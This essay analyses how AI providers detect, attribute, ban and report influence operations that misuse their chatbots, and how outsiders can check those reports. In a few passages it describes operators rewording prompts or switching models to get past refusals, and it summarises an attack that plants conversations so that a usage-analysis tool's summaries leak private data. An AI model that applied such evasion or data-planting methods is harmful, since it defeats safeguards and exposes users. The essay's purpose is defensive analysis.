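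Anthropic established the deception by combining evidence from the account with publicly available evidence. LKM had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites behind a single deployment. The journalists named in the bylines did not exist. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions.

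Anthropic says it disrupted this operation early, before the network could build a real audience. But the bans in its September report date from December 2025 at the earliest, so the account apparently stayed open for at least eleven weeks after those articles appeared. The network already had thousands of articles online by the time it was disrupted, so the disruption was early only in terms of audience.

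In the Bangladeshi operation, by contrast, one person used 29 Claude accounts. At 15 headlines a batch, its 1,500 or more headlines make about 100 batches, or three to four per account if the operator spread them evenly. A provider could easily overlook that much Bengali news in one account, but the same batch across 29 accounts is much harder to explain innocently. Anthropic doesn't say what first led it to connect the accounts, but it has since built detections based on the operation's behaviour.

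### Reading the conversations and finding the posts

A group of similar accounts is only a lead until someone reads what the users wrote. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff can review flagged conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say the company does not ban accounts automatically based on a grouping alone. Reviewers can look for things an honest user would have no reason to write. For example, the Bangladeshi operator called the output "fake news" and wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake", which leaves a reviewer little doubt about the purpose of the 15 headlines.

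Investigators also search public platforms for text that the model produced. In "Fish Food", an operation linked to the Russian Telegram network Rybar, a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar. Somebody might have copied a single tweet, but six matches from the same batch are hard to explain except as organised distribution.

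The matches also gave OpenAI a rare chance to compare audiences. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57, although both came from the same prompt. The account that posted the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers and the other account had 827, so OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

An exact match shows where the text was posted, but not how it got there. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached the six accounts, which also seem to have posted material its models did not write.

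Once investigators have found some of the accounts that post the material, they can look for others linked to them. OpenAI identified X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been leaked. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly amplified accounts that had, so OpenAI judged that they were probably part of the same network. OpenAI had more reason than usual to investigate because the claims targeted it.

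### The arithmetic of looking for something rare

No provider has published the figures needed to judge how well its detection works across all its users, and nobody outside the companies can currently measure them. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

If a service has 100 million accounts and 2,000 of them belong to influence operations, a classifier that detects 90% of those accounts will flag 1,800. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it will also wrongly flag about 100,000 of the almost 100 million innocent accounts. Fewer than 2% of the accounts it flags will belong to influence operations.

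The provider then applies a second check to the flagged accounts. It passes 80% of the real ones and 0.5% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Accounts in operations | Innocent accounts | Share in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 2,000 | 99,998,000 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,800 | about 100,000 | 1.8% |
| Left after the second check | 1,440 | about 500 | 74% |

With both checks, about three in four flags are now correct, but the checks together miss 560 (28%) of the 2,000 accounts that belong to influence operations.

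The second check also makes human review practical. At ten minutes per account, reviewing everything the classifier flagged would take about 17,000 hours, or more than nine years of one person's working time. Reviewing only the accounts left after the second check would take about 320 hours. About 500 of those accounts, or a quarter, still belong to innocent people, who would be cut off if the provider banned all the remaining accounts automatically. Some are probably campaign staff or marketers, and others might be dissidents who use a VPN because their government blocks the service.

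This improvement depends on the second check using different evidence. Another classifier given the same prompt would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. Anthropic reports that a classifier in its nuclear safeguards work flagged harmless conversations about current events. Hierarchical summarization correctly cleared them because it processed several flagged conversations together, which gave it more context.

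The result also depends heavily on how many accounts belong to operations. If 200 did instead of 2,000, the same two checks would leave 144 of them flagged, along with about 500 innocent accounts, so only 22% of the flags would be right. With 20,000, 97% would be right. The same tools could therefore give very different results in a quiet month and before a major election. A provider cannot tell from its flags alone how many accounts belong to operations, because it doesn't know how many it missed.

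The share of operations missed can differ from the 28% of accounts missed. An operation with one account, like LKM's, can be detected only through that account. An operation with 29 accounts offers more chances, and detecting one account may lead investigators to the rest. But if all 29 run the same program, a classifier that misses one may well miss them all.

Evidence on how real classifiers go wrong is limited. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged help with job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. The comparison did not test for a similar weakness with political text, which would matter because operators including those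 behind "Stop News" and "Fish Food" used ChatGPT for translation. It also treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, so it measured disagreement between the two systems, not the true error rate of either.

### Analysing usage without reading every conversation

Several of these findings relied on Clio, a tool Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It is meant to show how people use Claude without staff having to read their conversations. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The system converts these descriptions into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters. It discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private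 information.

Clio is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the original categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, sorting conversations by topic is much easier than recognising deception, so the test is weak evidence of how many influence operations Clio would find.

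Clio is best at finding common behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for rare behaviour and cannot determine what users intend or prove the absence of abuse. The minimum cluster size is a particular problem for finding influence operations. LKM used one account to supply 70 websites, so a system that discards clusters with only one account would discard LKM's activity.

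For safety work, Anthropic therefore turns some of the protections off. It drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that the tool never analyses the behaviour of specific individuals or customers. That statement describes the research version, whereas the safety version has to identify accounts so that Anthropic can ban them.

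Even the research version may reveal more than it should. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider can make the summaries expose details about another user by adding conversations to the data. On a local copy of Clio, the attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial conversations it targeted, although the share fell when the system analysed more conversations at once. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring further protections.

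The issue became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies through the tool. In the accompanying privacy audit, the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider an attacker who could both plant conversations and read the published results. The criticism seems fair, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried out such an attack on the live system.

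*Urania* (2025) describes an alternative that uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the published summaries can change if one conversation changes. The summaries are somewhat worse, and the guarantee covers single conversations but not everything one user has written. Extending it to whole users would protect people better but make the summaries less useful for detection, because results that must look almost the same with or without any one user cannot reveal an operation that runs from a single account. The public could learn a lot from summaries with this guarantee about how people use a model, but a provider would still need account-level records to catch someone like LKM.

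### Users the provider cannot see properly

All of these methods assume that the provider has a record of the conversations and knows which account belongs to whom. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. They often have good reasons, such as protecting patients' records or legal advice. The Anthropic safety runs that Tamkin and colleagues described excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with such agreements.

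A provider that doesn't retain conversations can still scan each request as it passes through. Security Arsenal's *Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for business customers that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This should help against requests that are harmful in themselves, but it may help less against influence operations, where the evidence is often many harmless-looking requests over several weeks. How much it helps will depend on what the monitoring system keeps after the conversation is deleted.

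A cloud company that resells a model, or a firm that builds an app on one, may know who the user is when the developer does not. Access is also resold without authorisation. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while its customers thought they were using Kimi. If one of those customers had been a propagandist, their requests would have been mixed with those of thousands of other people in Anthropic's records.

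The text of a request can still reveal who a user is. In the same traffic, Anthropic identified a user who was analysing surveillance footage of one person and whom it considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. But banning the account that relayed the request would not have removed that user from Moonshot's service. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from a blocked country, and it bans accounts that fail. This works against the reseller, but Anthropic may learn nothing about the reseller's customers.

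Stolen API keys also hide the real user. If a provider notices that a retailer's software has suddenly started generating text about foreign elections, it has to find out whether the retailer has a new project, has a dishonest employee or has had its key stolen, and each calls for a different response.

Operators may also divide their work between several models. The person behind "No Bell" asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Google's Gemini, and the "Stop News" operators used it to write prompts for a video tool that OpenAI could not identify. Claude did not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator's image prompts were probably meant for another company's model. Each provider then sees only part of the work. A company asked only for a picture of a crowded street has very little evidence of an influence operation, even if another company has the false story that the picture will illustrate.

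Companies can partly make up for this by sharing their findings. OpenAI recognised the operation it calls "A2Z" in one of Anthropic's cases only because Anthropic had published a detailed account. But when an operator runs one of the models on a private computer, there may be no other provider to ask.

### What a refusal does

Providers train their models to refuse some requests, but a refusal does not necessarily stop an operation. In a case described in OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

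The report stated that the operation had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI searched for one of them and found it in use on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. OpenAI's models did not appear to have made any of this material. The campaign had gone ahead even though ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

The refusal also did not lead to an immediate ban, since the user came back about two weeks later. A provider could treat refusals as leads, but many innocent users also receive them, including researchers, novelists and people who phrase a question badly, so refusals would need the same second check as any other flag. In this case the more useful evidence came from a request to edit a document, which ChatGPT would normally have no reason to refuse.

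Most of the work in an influence operation consists of ordinary tasks such as translating an article or shortening a comment, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to everyone else. When Anthropic's model did refuse a request, the operators often reworded it or settled for something milder. The builders of the Malaysian platform, for example, worked out cleaner wording and continued towards the same capability. Models also differ in what they refuse, so a refusal may only send the operator to another model.

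Refusals can still prevent particular harms. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The operation continued, but without an accusation from Claude that could have endangered those people.

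## Deciding whom to name, whom to warn and what to publish

Once investigators confirm that a group of accounts is running an influence operation, the provider has to judge who is behind it and decide when to cut off the accounts, whom to tell and how much to publish. The provider sets its own timetable, apart from any legal deadline for reporting.

### From a location to a government

A provider needs different evidence to determine where an operator works, which company employs them and who is paying for the work. Connection records, phone numbers and the language of the prompts help to establish a location. Uploaded documents and users' remarks about their jobs can identify an employer. Contracts, payment records and instructions from a client would show who commissioned the work, but operators seldom have a reason to put these into a chatbot.

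In two cases from June 2026, OpenAI judged that clusters of accounts likely originated in China, but it could describe the likely operators of only one. It thought a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients likely ran the first cluster, which it called "Data Center Bandwagon". The users in the second, "Tech and Tariffs", wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked how protests, petitioning and police incidents might affect public opinion. This suggests what kind of work they did but not who employed them, and OpenAI said it could not establish their affiliation.

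In the Emirati case, Anthropic went as far as naming a government. The user's standing instructions to Claude listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. This is better evidence than the slant of the content, because an admirer can run fake accounts supporting a politician without the politician's knowledge, or a rival can run them hoping they will be discovered and blamed on the politician.

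Providers express how certain they are in terms that intelligence agencies also use, but the agencies define them. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US agencies' analytic standard, defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. It treats confidence separately, as a judgement about the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. OpenAI's June report and Anthropic's September report use similar terms without defining them, so a reader can't tell whether "likely originated in China" means a probability of 60% or 90%.

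It helps when a provider rates its confidence in each claim separately. Anthropic described a surveillance operation against Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security rather than part of the service.

News coverage tends to lose these distinctions. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) called the operators "China-backed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called them state-backed hackers, although OpenAI had not accused them of hacking. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* was more careful, noting that OpenAI had not directly attributed either operation to the Chinese government.

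### A named company and an unknown client

In the Malaysian election case, Anthropic named a company but published little of the evidence against it. Anthropic reported "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, but did not say whether the evidence for them was payment records, computer code or the user's own remarks, or how confident it was.

BBS denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" the day after Anthropic's report came out, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The company said it was reviewing whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It planned to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings.

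A guilty company would probably deny it too, so the denial is weak evidence. But the company's explanation is possible, and some evidence would be consistent with it. For example, a former employee could have left the company's name in a code repository or kept using an old email address. Invoices to customers or payments from the company's bank account would be much harder for the company to explain. Anthropic could have said which kind of evidence it had without publishing the records.

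The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not identify who paid for the operation. The request to inflate the prime minister's view count, and the dossiers the operators fabricated about an opposition politician and civil-society groups, could point to a client who supported the government. But the operators were also pursuing a contract with the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the national regulator, so they may instead have been preparing a demonstration for a government they hoped to sell to. The published evidence fits both explanations, and the MCMC has denied any involvement.

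The reach figures are also doubtful. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account, but the numbers came from the operators' own software and Anthropic could not verify them. A firm that sells engagement has a reason to show its customers large numbers. The dashboard also had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, so even accurate counts would measure the fake accounts' activity more than the number of people reached. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two because it found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities.

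### Banning at once or watching longer

Anthropic says it bans the accounts involved once it has identified an operation. The argument for waiting to ban them is that the operator may reveal more. In "Dark Clark", for example, the operators wrote regular reports to their superior, so if OpenAI had banned them in the first week, it would probably have missed much of what it later learned about them.

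An early ban can leave important questions unanswered. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform that was still in its pilot stage. It found no evidence that anyone had used the platform's later stages against real targets, but it could identify the customers only as probably Arabic-speaking clients in the Gulf.

But while a provider watches an operation, it also keeps supplying it. If LKM's sites had published their 8,913 articles evenly over six months, each extra week of watching would have meant about 340 more. Waiting can also endanger particular people. The group that impersonated an Iranian activist was holding live conversations with his contacts inside Iran and recording their arrest histories. It is hard to think of anything a provider could learn from another week of watching that would justify the risk to those contacts.

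A provider that bans an account keeps the conversations it has already stored and loses only future evidence. A reasonable rule would therefore be to ban at once when the operation could endanger someone or when a vote is near. In other cases, the provider could wait a short, fixed period if it has a specific question to answer, such as whether a second account belongs to the same operator. Someone outside the investigation should approve the delay, because investigators will nearly always want to see more. Neither OpenAI's June report nor Anthropic's September report describes such a rule or gives the length of time investigators watched before acting.

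The provider should also coordinate the ban with the platforms. If it gives them the account names beforehand, they can remove the fake accounts at the same time, before the operator can rename them.

### Platforms, other providers and targets

Platforms mainly need account names, domains and exact text, which they can search for. Other model providers have more use for the operator's prompt templates, script names and habits, since the operator may well try their models next. Anthropic shared indicators with the relevant distribution platforms in the Bangladeshi case, and with industry and research partners in the Iranian and Russian state media cases.

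Anthropic says less about the people targeted. It says it contacted victims after intrusions by a group of data thieves, but it doesn't mention notifying anyone targeted in its nine influence cases. It may have notified some without reporting it. Those with reason to want a notice include the activist whose identity was copied, the 18 members of the European Parliament and journalists on whom the Emirati operator kept files, and the Malaysian politician in the fabricated dossiers.

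Such notices carry risks. A message from an American AI company could endanger someone in Iran, so it would be safer to warn the activist than each of his contacts. A politician who receives a notice may publish it for political advantage before the provider is sure of its findings. But someone whose name is on forged testimony or a false dossier can correct the record only if they know the document exists, and a provider can describe the forgery without revealing who made it.

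### Which authorities receive notices

Anthropic says it shares intelligence with "authorities and industry partners, where appropriate", but its influence cases don't name any authority. Neither does OpenAI's June report. Government bodies that could use this intelligence include Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the EU diplomatic service's team on foreign information manipulation, and Viginum, the French agency that looks for foreign digital interference. It is not public whether any of them regularly hears from model providers.

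In the United States, a provider used to have obvious government offices to contact. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force exchanged leads with technology companies, and in 2020 an FBI tip led Facebook to a small Russian network behind a fake news site called Peace Data. The Justice Department disbanded the task force in February 2025. In April, the State Department closed the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of censoring Americans. In August, the Director of National Intelligence announced she was winding down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had once directed.

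A company can still report a crime to the FBI. It is much less clear which office would now compare the company's findings with secret intelligence, or warn the people an operation is targeting. In June 2026, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, the chairman of the House energy committee, Brett Guthrie, wrote to the FBI director and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, two technology investors on the president's science council. He asked whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence in the debate over data centres. The Foreign Malign Influence Center would have been a more natural place to ask. The companies' own reports carry more weight when fewer officials can confirm or dispute them.

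In the Malaysian case, the MCMC began seeking clarification after Anthropic published its report in September. Neow Choo Seong, communications director of the Barisan Nasional coalition, asked why a private company had found the operation before the country's authorities did. By 23 November, the inquiry had stalled. Morden (2026) reports in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* that the deputy communications minister told parliament the regulator had no new information because Anthropic had not replied. An MP complained that the deputy minister had given the same answer on 11 November.

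Anthropic has not publicly explained the delay. It would have reason to be cautious, because the operators had tried to sell to the regulator and had promoted the head of its government. Handing over a user's conversations might help an honest investigation, or it might show a customer of the operators how much Anthropic knows. These concerns justify limiting the answer, but not leaving the request unanswered for more than two months. Anthropic could explain how it linked the platform to BBS and what it knows about the client, and insist on a formal legal request for personal data. Meanwhile, the regulator can investigate the indicators Anthropic has already published.

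### What a useful report contains

Investigators elsewhere need enough detail to find the same operation, and readers need enough to judge how much it mattered. The table compares the detail provided in two of the 2026 cases.

| Item | Anthropic on the Malaysian platform | OpenAI on "Data Center Bandwagon" |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of detection and ban | Neither, only a range of December 2025 to August 2026 for the whole report | Neither |
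| Account counts | One Claude account and about 1,000 X accounts | None |
| Indicators | Domains, server addresses, code repositories and account names | Hashtags and screenshots of posts |
| Reach | Category Two, with the dashboard figures marked as unverified | No meaningful breakout |
| Method of discovery | "Internal detections" | Not stated |
| Confidence | "Clear links" to BBS, with no level given | "Likely" for the country and the kind of employer |
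| Anything withheld, and why | Not stated | Employer not named, with no reason given |

Both companies leave out the dates, which they could easily provide. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a Danish version of an AFP story, notes that Anthropic did not say when the Malaysian operation began or how long it lasted. The operators registered the domain of their fake news site on 10 May 2026, so the ban probably came between then and the end of August. Malaysians therefore learned of the operation between ten days and four months after Anthropic had stopped it. The difference matters because a general election is approaching.

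The last row is just as important. When a report leaves out the client's name, readers should know whether the provider could not find it, was not sure enough to publish it, or withheld it at an investigator's request. Anthropic does this for LKM by stating that it could not confirm the customers. It also published a sample of LKM's fake news sites and offered the full list of domains and accounts separately, which is a sensible way to help other investigators without publishing everything.

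A provider can release this information in stages. Platforms and other providers need indicators on the day of the ban, while a short public notice could follow within weeks and a full report later. Timing is harder before an election, because a report published a few days before the vote can itself affect the result, especially if the attribution is wrong. In that period, the provider should tell the platforms and the electoral authority immediately, but go public only if the material has reached real voters who need to recognise it.

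### What publication can cost

Operators study how they get caught. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users uploaded a report that analysed Facebook's systems and advised keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Such operators presumably read threat reports too. After Anthropic revealed that Iranian officials had named their employers in conversations with Claude, some of the officials' colleagues will have become more careful.

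Providers should withhold some details but continue to publish. They should normally include a fake news site's domain, which is of little use to its owner once platforms have blocked it and may lead another investigator to more of the network. The exact pattern that triggers a provider's detection system should normally be withheld, because publishing it would help outsiders less and would show operators what to change.

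Publishing a report can also give a failed campaign an audience. Most of the posts OpenAI found in its June cases drew little or no engagement, but Bloomberg, NPR, Axios and WIRED covered the cases after the report came out. Far more people have almost certainly read about the data-centre campaign than saw its posts. An operator who writes reports to a superior, as those behind "Dark Clark" did, could present the coverage as a success. If nobody noticed an operation, the provider may only need to give the indicators to platforms and include the case in a published total. A full account makes more sense if the method is new or if someone needs a warning.

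Naming the wrong party may do the most harm. Malaysiakini looked BBS up in the Turkish trade registry and printed the names of its two owners, so an accusation against a small company soon became one against identifiable people. Anthropic's report includes no response from BBS. Once the accounts are gone and the platforms have acted, asking the company for a response puts little at risk. A provider that intends to name a private company should show it the evidence first, publish its answer and correct the report if the answer shows a mistake.

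OpenAI avoided this risk by not naming the Chinese technology company in its June report. The omission also prevents the company from defending itself and journalists from checking the claim. Withholding the name still seems right because the identification was only "likely", but OpenAI should have given its reason.

### OpenAI and the data centres

These decisions are hardest to trust when the provider has money at stake. OpenAI is raising money to build data centres in the United States, and CyberScoop notes that it "is not a neutral party" in the debate about them. On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published a report accusing Chinese operators of attacking data centres and OpenAI. The report does not mention OpenAI's building plans.

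The evidence for a covert operation is fairly good. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about prices in a grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available in future. The comics blamed data centres for higher household bills, and apparently fake X accounts posted them next to links to real news stories. The same cluster also tried to harass Chinese dissidents, including Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li". An American who objected to a data centre would have little reason to do that, which strengthens the case for a Chinese operator.

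In "Tech and Tariffs", the users asked for cartoons that criticised US trade and technology policy and showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked these users to the X accounts that made false claims about leaked ChatGPT data, partly because accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them on its own initiative. These details make it likely that the accounts were fake, but they are weaker evidence that one team ran both groups.

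OpenAI compared the attacks on it with a 2022 campaign by the Chinese network Spamouflage against Lynas, a rare earths company planning a plant in Texas. This precedent makes a campaign against OpenAI more plausible. OpenAI also noted that the false claims followed new US tariffs and a Communist Party meeting that made AI a priority. The timing is much weaker evidence, because some event of this kind would fall close to almost any date.

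OpenAI's full report gives the lowest reach rating, Category One, in its discussion of "Tech and Tariffs", while CyberScoop reports one Category One rating and one Category Two for the two campaigns.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the public concerns were real. Its report describes the campaign as an attempt to exploit "existing public concerns" about energy prices and the local effects of data centres. Nimmo told reporters that "this was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate". A Gallup poll that WNYC cites found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

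### How others used the finding

Politicians and investors were already blaming China before OpenAI published its report. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a huge Utah data centre, claimed that two local organisations were "cells" working for the Chinese government, and named current and former employees. Both organisations denied it. WNYC reports that tax records for one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years. Five days before OpenAI's report, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) described industry groups making similar claims and critics replying that the industry was using China as a bogeyman.

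These people could now point to a finding from a well-known company, OpenAI, even though the report contained nothing about Chinese money for American protesters. Nickel and colleagues expected Republicans and supporters of the AI industry to use it this way. By August, people were sharing this and other reports as if they proved conclusively that Chinese influence was significant, according to *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026). Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, thought the foreign activity was tiny compared with the local backlash. There is less public evidence that particular politicians cited OpenAI's report than that they made accusations before it came out.

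Independent researchers mostly agreed that the Chinese role was small. Linvill told WNYC that his team at Clemson "haven't found much" and that China's bots were not posting much about data centres. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought the complaints came from real people with genuine opinions. The experts in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* also doubted the funding claims and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

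Gizmodo went further and called the report a convenient narrative for technology companies, because it lets them treat opposition to their projects as foreign manipulation. A critique on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, made a broader objection to an earlier OpenAI threat report. It argued that such reports concentrate on countries the United States considers enemies and make large-scale surveillance by an unaccountable company seem normal.

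OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign's reach, and Nimmo took care to prevent the most obvious misreading. Publishing a case with a low rating was not unusual either, since OpenAI has done so since 2024. The conflict of interest is more visible in how OpenAI presented the case. It devoted a separate report to two campaigns with almost no audience, called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". A reader could easily conclude that opposition to data centres helps Beijing, although OpenAI never says so.

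Anthropic has similar conflicts. Its September report also covers distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic is the injured party in those cases. A provider can't avoid such cases and shouldn't hide an attack because it was the target, but it should state its interest at the start of the report and apply a selection rule it has published in advance. Outside tests of whether its reports are accurate and complete would also help.

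OpenAI could also have published the date it banned the accounts. WNYC places the data-centre activity in the winter, but the report came out in June, a week after Guthrie's letter to the FBI. The investigation may have taken that long, or OpenAI may have chosen a moment when the finding would be useful. Without the date of the ban, nobody outside the company can tell how long it held the finding before publishing.

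## How outsiders can check a provider's report

An outsider checking a threat report has to ask whether each operation in it existed, whether the provider identified the right people and judged the operation's importance correctly, and whether the report leaves out other operations. Public evidence is often enough to establish whether an operation existed, and it sometimes helps identify who ran it. It is of little use for finding omissions, because confirming every case in a report doesn't reveal the ones left out.

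### Matching a report to public posts

The simplest check is to look up what the provider says it found. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the full version of its first influence report, reproduced a post by the Russian operation Doppelganger on the humour site 9GAG. The post had 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. Three of the accounts that replied to it were created in late April 2024 and had engaged only with the operation's posts. Anyone could open those profiles and see the fake engagement without access to ChatGPT's logs.

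This evidence may not stay up for long. By the time OpenAI measured the attention the Israeli firm STOIC had attracted, Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts, and OpenAI warned that its figures might be incomplete. Doppelganger also restricted its websites to visitors from the target country and, apparently by mistake, made some Polish articles visible only from France, so a researcher in Warsaw could not have seen them. Dated archive copies help, and Anthropic links to them for some of the posts in its September 2026 report.

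A match shows that the text was public, but not that a model wrote it. A journalist who pasted a propaganda post into ChatGPT for translation would leave the same words in the logs. An operator's draft would appear in the logs before the post was published and the journalist's copy would appear after, but only someone who can see the logs can check the times. Similarly, Anthropic published an identifier that ties LKM's fake news sites to one web hosting account. A researcher can use it to confirm that the sites belong together, but not that Claude wrote the articles.

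### Confirmation by other companies

The STOIC case shows how much investigators can add to one another's work, and how hard it is to tell whether they worked independently. CyberScoop reported that the researcher Marc Owen Jones and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) flagged the campaign in early 2024, before any company had named the firm behind it. DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) described at least 50 accounts on Facebook, 18 on Instagram and more than 100 on X that were promoting an invented group called United Citizens for Canada.

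Meta started its own investigation after reading DFRLab's work. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) says that Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts and linked them to STOIC. That is about ten times the number of Facebook accounts DFRLab had counted. OpenAI named the same firm in the same month, and both companies listed the same four websites, including one for the invented Canadian group and one called the Good Samaritan, which ranked American universities by safety.

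The matching reports from Meta and OpenAI are good evidence that the operation was real, because Meta could see the fake accounts and OpenAI could see the prompts. They are weaker evidence that STOIC ran it, because neither company published the records it used to identify the firm. OpenAI also cited DFRLab's research and says it shares indicators with its peers, so the two companies may not have found the websites on their matching lists independently. Separately, The New York Times, Haaretz and the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter found that the client was Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which had paid for the campaign. The ministry denied this.

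The published websites also let outsiders find more accounts that may belong to the operation. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes more than 50, at least 12 of which promoted the Good Samaritan site. Most of them attacked Qatar, a theme OpenAI's report had mentioned but not explored. DFRLab presented the link to STOIC as possible but unproven. That caution seems right, since Franklin and colleagues warn that sharing an operation's links isn't enough to attribute an account to it.

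DFRLab also noted that 43 of the accounts last posted on 28 May 2024, which it said was days after the two companies exposed the network. But OpenAI's announcement is dated 30 May, so publicity from its report can't have stopped the accounts. They may have stopped posting because the companies had already acted against the operators. The shared date still suggests that one team ran these accounts.

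Confirmation can also reveal links between operations that seemed separate. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites belonging to an Iranian operation it called STORM-2035. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), this led OpenAI to a group of ChatGPT accounts that were also producing posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared what it had found, and Meta recognised the Instagram account as part of an Iranian campaign it had removed in 2021 for targeting Scotland.

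In June 2024, OpenAI banned the accounts behind the "A2Z" operation, which had used ChatGPT to write biographies for fake accounts and posted mainly about Azerbaijan and its neighbours. The social media accounts OpenAI had identified then stopped posting throughout the European, British and French election periods, so the ban looked like a success. In March 2025, Anthropic, a competing provider, described a commercial network that had used Claude to run about a hundred social media accounts. Seven months later, OpenAI said the same actor was behind both operations.

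That link makes Anthropic's case more credible, because OpenAI recognised the operator from its own records. It also shows that the 2024 ban did not stop the operator, which may have moved to Claude after losing ChatGPT or used both all along. However, OpenAI published only its conclusion, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or judge whether it is based on a shared email address or a similar style of prompt.

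### Leaked invoices from the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic case has unusually good evidence from outside the companies. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (May 2026) drew on 1,400 pages of leaked files from Politology, the influence organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over from Wagner. The investigators described Radio Lengo Songo as a station that Wagner had created and funded, and named Artur Tevosyan, a Russian translator, as Politology's media manager in the country. Tevosyan did not reply to their email.

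They then obtained invoices from April and May 2026 for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, at a little over €20 a month each. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) explains how the email addresses on the invoices led to Tevosyan. The billing address was a building with tourist flats in central Madrid. One OpenAI invoice carried the name of a man who had been stationed at the French embassy in Bangui and whom outlets tied to Politology had recently smeared.

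The investigators gave this information to both companies. OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended the accounts. It said the users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews about the country. Anthropic replied only that it was investigating. In September it described a Russian-speaking Claude user in Bangui as Politology's local media coordinator. Anthropic did not name the user, but the job, the city and the source of the tip all match.

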